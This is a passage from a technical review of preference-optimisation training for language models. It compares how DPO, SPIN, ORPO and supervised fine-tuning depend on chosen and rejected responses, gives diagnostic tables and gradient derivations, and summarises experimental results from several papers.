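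Changing the loss may help less than individual papers suggest. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 tests. Small real gains could miss that threshold, so the result doesn't show that all the losses are equally good. It does suggest tuning the learning rate and stopping point of plain DPO before adopting a variant.

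### What to log during training

A developer can't distinguish the two results in the first table of this section by the margin and the loss alone, so they should also record each answer's log-probability, on both training and held-out pairs. Generating answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint lets them track the answers' length and quality too. To detect squeezing, it also helps to measure the log-probability of the most likely token at each position and of good answers that aren't in any pair.

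| Pattern | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Both log-probabilities fall, but held-out quality holds | Probably benign displacement | Continue, and read samples |
| Both fall, and new answers contradict the chosen ones | Catastrophic displacement | Remove pairs of similar answers |
| Both fall, the most likely tokens gain, and answers repeat phrases | Squeezing | Lower the learning rate or resample the rejected answers |
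| The chosen answer holds steady, the rejected one collapses, and other tasks get worse | Excessive suppression | Use an earlier checkpoint |
| The margin grows on training pairs but not on held-out ones | Memorised labels | Stop earlier and check for ties |
| The margin grows quickly on both, but quality doesn't improve | A shortcut such as style or truncation | Audit the pairs |
| Answers lengthen without improving | Length bias in the labels | Compare lengths within pairs |

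Several faults can occur together, so the patterns show only where to look first. Implicit rewards include the factor $\beta$, so rewards from runs with different values of $\beta$ are comparable only after each is divided by its own $\beta$. Numerical precision also matters, since Yuan's margins were up to 3.4 times as large on the compressed model used for training as on the uncompressed one.

The quality measure also needs checking. At one checkpoint in Yuan's experiment, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to drop to 61.6% because the scorer required an exact match and the model had begun to write "1" where the reference had "Item 1". Counting such equivalents as correct gave 98.8%.

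## How much the rejected response changes the result

The most direct way to measure the effect of rejected responses is to keep the chosen ones fixed and replace or remove the rejected ones. In most such experiments, this affects the result less than changing the chosen responses does. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone sometimes does as well as DPO or better.

### Rejected answers that cancel out

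Theorem 4.5 of Pan and colleagues covers an extreme case. The chosen answers come from a fixed source, such as demonstrations, and the policy writes new rejected answers at every training step. The weight $w$ in the DPO gradient starts at 1/2, so the rejected answers' share of the first step is proportional to the average of $g_r$. For answers sampled from the policy itself, that average is zero:

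$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A single rejected answer still changes the model, but these changes cancel out over many samples. Training then only makes the chosen answers more likely, in the same way that supervised fine-tuning would.

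After the first step, $w$ is no longer exactly 1/2. Pan and colleagues approximate it by the straight line $\frac12 + \frac14 z$, where $z$ is the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

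The second term is a weak pull towards the reference model, with a factor of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula omits a correction to the strength of the supervised push. Pan and colleagues expect this correction to be positive, but successful training gives the chosen answer the higher implicit reward, which lowers $w$ and makes the correction negative. The approximation also fails for large margins. At a margin of 2, the linear approximation gives a weight of zero, while the true weight is 0.12.

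SPIN stores its samples, so it meets the theorem's conditions only at the first step of each round. Later in the round, the rejected answers still come from $\pi_t$, and their average gradient under the current policy is $-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Training against them increases that divergence, so once the policy has started to move, they push it further from $\pi_t$.

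### When a scorer picks the rejected answer

The cancellation depends on the rejected answers following the policy's distribution, and selecting them by score changes how often each answer is rejected. In the three-answer example, suppose training adjusts one number per answer and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The chosen answers then push each answer's number, on average, by the answer's frequency among them minus its probability under the policy. For the rejected answers, the push is the same calculation using their frequencies, with the sign reversed.

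| Source of the push | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the demonstration | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Choosing the better of two samples | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.21 |
| Rejecting a random sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejecting the worse of two samples | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.21 |

With two samples per prompt, the rejected response supplies half of the average first step, for any model. The better and worse responses together are just two ordinary samples, whose average gradient is zero, so their separate averages are equal and opposite. Rejecting the worse response therefore has exactly the same average effect on that step as choosing the better one.

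Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, estimate how much the first step on a pair improves the model. Let $q_c$ and $q_r$ be the two answers' scores on some external measure of quality. If the gradients of the two answers are nearly at right angles and have the same squared length $C$, expected quality rises by about

$$\frac{C\beta}{2}\,(q_c - q_r)$$

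All pairs start with the same weight, but a training step on a pair with a wide gap should improve the model more. The right-angle assumption fails when the two answers in a pair are nearly identical, as in the pairs of refusals that weakened safety training.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone

Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they had five stored answers ranked by a reward model, and they always used the best as the chosen response. They trained one model only with supervised fine-tuning on these answers, and another with DPO, using rejected answers sampled from the current policy. The table also includes their result for DPO with the worst stored answer as the rejected response. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations, and each figure is an average of three runs.

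| Prompts | Training | Length-controlled win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant | Supervised | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant | DPO, current policy's answers rejected | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| Open Assistant | DPO, worst stored answer rejected | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |
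| UltraFeedback | Supervised | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, current policy's answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, worst stored answer rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Supervised training and DPO with the current policy's answers gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons. The supervised runs used twice the learning rate of the DPO runs, which may explain some of this lead.

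Rejecting the worst stored answer instead of the current policy's answers made little difference to the win rate on UltraFeedback, but it raised the IFEval score by 2.9 points and the TruthfulQA score by 4.2.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference between SPIN and supervised training. One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning on all of UltraChat lowered the Zephyr model's leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23, whereas the first round of SPIN, using a quarter of the dataset, raised it to 60.80. The extra supervised epoch lowered MMLU by 3 points and GSM8K by 0.9.

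The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Chen and colleagues reused demonstrations. Zephyr had already been trained on the UltraChat demonstrations, so training it further to imitate them could do little more than make it memorise them. Pan and colleagues removed prompts that had been used in their model's supervised fine-tuning, so the model could still learn much from imitating the chosen answers.

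This explains why supervised training stalled, but not why SPIN kept improving, because the theorem gives both methods the same average first step. They differ later in the round, when SPIN's stored samples begin to push the policy away from its starting point. At $\beta = 0.1$, SPIN's target also lies far beyond the demonstrators' distribution, so training can still change the policy even when demonstrations and samples differ only slightly. Running both methods on new demonstrations would test this explanation.

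### Where supervised training beat DPO

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) compared three training methods on the same 100,000 pairs. The task was to fill a gap in a program, given the code before and after it. The chosen response was the developer's real code. An OpenAI model wrote the rejected one, after being told to introduce a plausible error such as a call to a method that doesn't exist.

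Supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen responses, while DPO and ORPO also used the rejected ones. ORPO adds a penalty on the rejected response to the supervised loss and needs no reference model. The table shows how often two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the real code exactly on Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 such gaps.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
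| None | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| Supervised | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 24.2 |

The rejected responses added at most one point with ORPO, and DPO made both models far worse. Erfanian and colleagues attribute the drop to DPO models writing past the end of the gap. But cutting each answer to the correct number of lines raised the larger model's score only from 24.2 to 25.8, so most of the failed answers also contained wrong code.

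Likelihood displacement may be another cause, since many pairs differ in only one name. ORPO's supervised term counteracts this displacement. The learning rate may also have contributed. The supervised runs used $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate Pan and colleagues used for DPO, and a DPO run at that rate could easily damage a model.

Erfanian and colleagues also used the rejected responses indirectly, to select the chosen ones. They rated a prompt as harder when more of three judge models wrongly marked its rejected response as correct. Supervised training on 5,000 easy, medium or hard examples gave scores of 32.7, 37.4 and 37.7 respectively. This is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because 5,000 random examples from the same pool gave only 18.7, when a mixture of the three groups should have scored between them. All four results were also below the untrained model's 42.9.

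*Generating Storytelling Images with Rich Chains-of-Reasoning* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with rejected responses from the model in training. The task was to write a short scene that a single picture could show. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,000 scenes, which served as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and as chosen responses for DPO. An image generator turned each trained model's scenes into pictures, and an automatic evaluator scored the richness of the stories in them.

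| Model | Start | Supervised | DPO, own scenes rejected | DPO, own and a smaller model's scenes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5 | 57.2 | 47.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.3 | 57.0 | 50.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1 | 48.4 | 40.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 49.5 |

Supervised training beat DPO with the model's own scenes as the rejected responses on all five models, and human ratings gave the same result. DPO may have done worse because it mainly made the model's old scenes less likely. DPO preserved more variety than supervised training in four of the five models, with almost no difference in the fifth.

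Adding rejected scenes from a smaller model raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 28 points, the largest effect of any change to the rejected responses in these experiments. Song and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller models writing long narratives instead of single scenes, so that rejecting them taught brevity. But Llama-3.1-8B's own scenes averaged 359 words, about twice the length of GPT-4.1's, so its original pairs already had that contrast in length. The change also doubled the number of pairs, and therefore the number of training steps. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 3 points from the same change. Each score comes from 30 scenes, so much of the difference between the two gains could be chance.

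### Changing the quality of one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They labelled the five stored answers to each prompt best, high, medium, low and worst by reward-model score. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which started at 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
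| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the UltraFeedback win rate by 2.9 points when the best answer was always chosen. Changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7 points when the worst answer was always rejected. The chosen answers had this larger effect even though their average reward score varied less, by 4.0 points compared with 5.3 for the rejected answers. A one-point change in the chosen answer's score therefore had about five times the effect of a one-point change in the rejected answer's score.

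Supervised fine-tuning on the same best answers gave a win rate of 35.8, within the range of the four DPO runs that used them. By this measure, training on a good chosen answer alone worked as well as pairing it with a poorly matched rejected answer.

On UltraFeedback, the win rate, MMLU and IFEval all improved each time the quality of the rejected answer dropped. The improvement is small but looks real. Pan and colleagues conclude that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected answer gets better or worse, which is true of Open Assistant but not of UltraFeedback.

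Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of the rejected answers more cleanly in another test, where they kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0. In a second dataset, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it from 28.4 to 29.2. When they instead improved both answers and kept the gap nearly constant, the win rate rose by 8.7 points with a large gap and 7.1 points with a small one.

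These results agree with those of Xiao and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues call the rejected answer the key to good results, but their recommended pairs beat pairs of the best and worst of five answers by only about 3 points, and some of that gain may come from the chosen answers, which also changed. The papers differ on whether the worst answer should be the rejected one. Pan and colleagues used the worst of five, whereas Xiao and colleagues saw harm from using the worst of several hundred, which is much more likely to be broken.

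A reward score also doesn't capture everything about a rejected answer. Pan and colleagues gained 4.9 points by mixing in some of the policy's own answers, more than they gained from any change in the rejected answer's quality tier when the best answer was the chosen one.

### Best against worst and best against random

Khaki and colleagues compared two ways to choose the rejected response in their RS-DPO experiments. Both used the highest-scoring sample as the chosen response. One rejected the lowest-scoring sample, and the other rejected a random sample from the rest. According to Pan and colleagues, the two methods gave similar results on several tasks.

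When 16 samples are sorted by score, their average gradients sum to zero. The 15 samples below the best therefore have a combined gradient equal and opposite to the best one's, and a random choice among them contributes one fifteenth of that on average. To first order, best-against-random training thus begins almost as supervised fine-tuning on the best answer, while best-against-worst training also pushes the model substantially away from poor answers.

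If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses scores on average 3.5 standard deviations above the worst and 1.9 above a random one of the other 15. By Jin and colleagues' estimate, the first step on a best-against-worst pair should therefore bring nearly twice the improvement of a first step on a best-against-random pair.

Several things could prevent this from showing up in the final results. Many optimisers, including AdamW, rescale their updates, so a gradient twice as long in the same direction produces a step of about the same size. Pairs of very different answers also lose their weight in training sooner, and some of the lowest-scoring answers may be truncated or repetitive. The similar results suggest that most of the improvement comes from choosing the best sample, but they don't show that a random rejected answer is always as good.

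### SPIN against DPO on fixed preference data

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a Zephyr model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The DPO model averaged 61.31 on the leaderboard. SPIN was slightly behind after one round and ahead after two. By the fourth round its lead was 1.85 points, half of which came from GSM8K. Both methods started from the same supervised model, but they differed in many other ways.

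| | SPIN | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | UltraChat, already used in supervised fine-tuning | UltraFeedback |
| Chosen answers | Demonstrations the model had trained on | New answers from various models, rated highly by GPT-4 |
| Rejected answers | The current model's | Lower-rated answers from various models |
| Pairs | 50,000 in the first round, then 100,000 per round | About 62,000 |
| Reference model | Renewed every round | The supervised model |

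Any row of the table could explain the result, so the comparison can't show that a model's own samples make better rejected answers.

After four rounds of SPIN, Chen and colleagues trained the final model on the UltraFeedback pairs. This raised its average score from 63.16 to 64.05, with gains of 5.2 points on TruthfulQA and 4.3 on Winogrande and a loss of 1.0 on GSM8K. The chosen answers in these pairs were new to the model, so the improvement may not have come from the rejected ones.

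### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a plain sample with one selected by a scorer as the rejected response while keeping the prompts, chosen responses and compute equal. The comparison by Khaki and colleagues comes closest, but it uses the best sample rather than a demonstration as the chosen response.

A direct test would compare three training runs on the same demonstrations, with one demonstration per prompt. Two runs would use the demonstration as the chosen response and take the rejected response from five answers written by the supervised model. One of these runs would use a random answer, and the other would use the answer the reward model scored lowest. The third run would use only supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Each method would need its own learning rate search, and the demonstrations would have to be new to the model.

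The plain sample would have an advantage at equal compute because it needs only one answer per prompt. At the speeds measured in SPIN's first round, taking five samples per prompt instead of one would double the compute for the round, even before scoring. With that compute, the developer could instead train on twice as many prompts with one sample each, so using the lowest-scoring of five samples would be worthwhile only if it improved the model more than those extra prompts would.
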